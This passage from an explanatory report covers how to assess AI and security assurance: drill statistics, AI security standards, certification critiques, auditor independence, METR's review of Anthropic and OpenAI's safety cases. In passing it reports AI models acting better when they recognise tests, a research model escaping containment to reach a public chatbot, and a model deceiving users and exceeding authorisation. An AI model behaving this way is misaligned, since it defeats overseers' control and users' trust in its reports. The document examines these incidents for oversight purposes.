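The 14% failure rate is an upper limit, not a best guess, but the bank can't dismiss the rates below it. If the true rate were 10%, about one bank in eight would still pass all 20 drills. If the bank has 30 real leaks a year, a 14% failure rate would leave about four keys working after the deadline.

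| Drills, all successful | Highest failure rate consistent with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure in 20 drills would raise the limit from 14% to about 22%. More drills would lower the limit, but at one a week the bank would need more than a year to complete 59, and by then some of the staff from the first drills would have left.

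The calculation assumes that staff are as likely to fail in a drill as in a real leak, which is often untrue. An engineer can revoke the assessor's key without hesitation because nothing depends on it. The bank's payment system may depend on a real key, and an engineer who fears causing an outage at 5 p.m. on a Friday may wait until Monday to revoke it. A drill that begins with a phone call to the security team also skips the step that failed at xAI, where the first alert went to a single employee.

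The bank can make the drills more realistic by choosing the time at random, sending the first alert by the usual route, and including keys that live programs use, with a replacement ready in case something breaks. It should also report the results for these harder keys separately. If only four of the 20 drills involved such keys, four successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% for them.

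Tests may not show how an AI model behaves in real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. OpenAI has advised developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set a level of recognition at which further progress is blocked, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### What the main standards ask for

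A bank that can't run drills at its suppliers may ask whether they meet a recognised standard. Standards differ in the evidence they require and in whether anybody checks it.

| Standard | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Strongest evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice for AI cyber security | Voluntary, since January 2025 | 13 security principles | Tests before release |
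| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary European standard, since December 2025 | The same principles as formal requirements | Tests before release |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | In force since December 2023; companies can obtain a certificate | A system for managing AI risks | Records and internal audits |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary, final since July 2024 | Secure development practices for generative AI | Tests, which nobody outside has to check |
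| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Security goals that each organisation adapts | Left to the organisation |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; application due in August 2026, with a delay proposed | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Tests and measured accuracy |
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | The same | A quality management system for their providers | Written procedures, records and planned tests |

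The British code and the European standard share a history. ETSI, a European standards organisation, first published the requirements as a technical specification in April 2025. ETSI (2026) announced the full standard in January, and its principles cover five stages from design to the end of a system's life. Organisations must test their incident and recovery plans, so an assessor can ask for the test results as well as the plans. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists no EU law that the standard supports, so a company shouldn't assume that following it satisfies the AI Act.

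ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation more than to any model. A company must set a policy, assess its AI risks, choose safeguards, audit itself and have its managers review the results. It can leave out a safeguard from the standard's list if it explains why. An outside auditor can then certify that the company follows this process, but the standard sets no minimum score for a model.

NIST's secure-development profile, SP 800-218A, adds tasks for AI models to the agency's general advice on writing secure software. Its newer Cyber AI Profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026. *Jana Farmer and Yusef Abutouq Cybersecurity Insight* expects a fuller public draft to follow. After three working sessions in April and May, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*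 page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the name changed because an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A supplier that claims to comply with this profile is therefore claiming compliance with a draft.

NIST also published two narrower documents in 2026. SP 800-239, a draft on the security of AI data centres, was open for comment until 25 September. The other, issued with two other US agencies, lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. One practice is to confirm that containment works before the agents resume, which requires testing it rather than relying on a closed ticket.

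Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and requires providers to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 17 requires written procedures for testing, data management, suppliers and incident reports, and a description of who is accountable for what. Providers must also collect data on how their systems perform after sale, which is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring evidence of outcomes. For most high-risk uses, including credit assessment, the provider judges its own compliance before sale. Authorities can inspect its documents later and impose fines.

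Companies can now use AI to compare their policies with a standard. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*, NIST published a draft guide to this in August 2026, with sample prompts, but stressed that its examples are not assurance methods. Such a comparison may reveal a missing rule, but a model that reads only the bank's policies can't check whether an old key still works.

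### Does certification reward paperwork?

Critics of certification object that companies learn to satisfy the auditor instead of reducing the risk. Documents are easier to produce than working safeguards, and an auditor who is on site for three days can read many policies but run few drills. The company also pays the auditor and often chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A dangerous product can therefore have a genuine certificate, much as malicious packages had valid attestations in May 2026.

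Defenders reply that paperwork does some good by itself. To pass an audit, a company has to name an owner for each safeguard and keep records, and without those nobody can run a useful test or find out later what went wrong. Customers and governments can also enforce a written commitment. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that the US government has made some of NIST's security publications binding on its contractors. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle claims that it had not met the cybersecurity requirements in its defence and space contracts. The government could hardly have brought such a case without written requirements.

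Research on older certificates offers some support to each side. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get and most useful to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways.

A certificate can also go out of date quickly. Auditors certified the US retailer Target under the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013. Two months later, thieves who had got in with a supplier's stolen password began copying about 40 million customers' card details. Verizon's 2015 report on payment-card security found that fewer than a third of companies still met the whole standard less than a year after passing.

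The most favourable figures come from Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that covers five basic safeguards, such as prompt software updates and restricted access. According to the UK government, organisations with these safeguards make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Part of the difference is probably due to careful organisations being more likely to join.

Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson dealt with this problem better in a 2018 study of US hospitals. They matched hospitals that had declared they met a federal standard for electronic records, which included data protection, with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how the number of breaches changed in each group. The declaring hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the following year. Their accidental internal breaches rose at first and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between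 the standard and breaches by malicious insiders.

None of this research concerns AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a long-term comparison of certified and uncertified companies. Judging by older schemes, certification probably helps most when it requires a few specific safeguards and someone tests them, and least when it is easy to obtain and nobody checks again. The bank can reasonably prefer a certified labelling firm, but it should still check the labels itself.

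A buyer should also read the wording closely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001, the main standard for managing information security, and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations. "Aligned with" could mean that an auditor has issued a certificate or only that the company has followed the standard's advice. In a SOC 2 Type II evaluation, an outside accountant examines whether safeguards worked over a period of months, which is stronger evidence than a written policy. The buyer should ask for the certificate, the list of systems it covers and any exceptions the auditor reported. The list matters because a programme designed to protect customer data may not cover the training and test systems where the incidents of summer 2026 began.

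### Who judges

The assessor's independence can matter as much as the standard. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a share of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from how the auditors were paid.

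METR, which evaluates AI models, accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments and is funded by donations, although the companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR therefore depends on the companies for access. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR based part of its confidence on OpenAI's own answers to an "assurance checklist", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Anthropic removed nothing from the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but the review relied only on Anthropic's written report.

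METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic went much further. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up the company's research. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If the company underestimates the speed-up, it may strengthen its safeguards too late.

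In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic did not consider the threshold crossed. METR then spent 11 weeks checking this assessment. It received a private version of the report, test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times.

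METR concluded that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra notes that, in the week METR published the review, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

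Outside review was valuable here because METR could compare the company's conclusion with the data behind it. METR had already objected to the evidence in the previous report, from February. METR (2026) pointed out that people tend to give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like the one Anthropic had used, and that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Readers of the November assessment can't make the same comparison. METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on it, but had no other remedy. It wrote that "the public must rely on our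 judgment more than we consider ideal".

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR had warned about. This is a better reason for redacting them than avoiding embarrassment, and Anthropic did let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion. But outsiders can't judge whether every redaction was necessary. METR also says its view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed data, so a reader with less data could easily reach a different conclusion.

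A second reviewer, such as a government institute, could read the same evidence as METR separately and report whether it agreed. The public would then no longer depend on one organisation's judgement, and no secrets would have to be published. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress should demand the full report. AI companies also support more permanent arrangements. OpenAI has backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, although a body run by the companies would have to show that it can rule against them.

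### OpenAI's safety cases

A reviewer also needs claims that are specific enough to be proved wrong. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases for this purpose, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

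"Our containment is strong" is too vague to test, while "No model in training can reach the live internet" can be proved false by a single connection. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape containment. In September it learned that such a claim can fail, when a research model got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models.

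OpenAI's governance framework requires the company, when it accepts a risk, to record why and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. The bank could do the same on one page for exposed credentials. It would claim that every exposed key stops working within an hour and cite the drills as evidence. The reasoning would no longer hold if a drill failed, the bank began to use a new type of credential, or half the security team left.

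A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as a formality.

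OpenAI acknowledged in September that it was still working towards safety cases. It said they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity. Its own staff and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the decisions, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

One way to tell whether such reviews have any force is to look for a release they stopped. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release, after internal tests found that it deceived users about its actions more often than the previous model and went beyond what users had authorised. The cancellation shows that poor test results can outweigh a launch date at OpenAI, at least when the tests detect the problem. An assessor at the bank could ask to see the last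 change that a failed test blocked, and ask who wanted to release it anyway.
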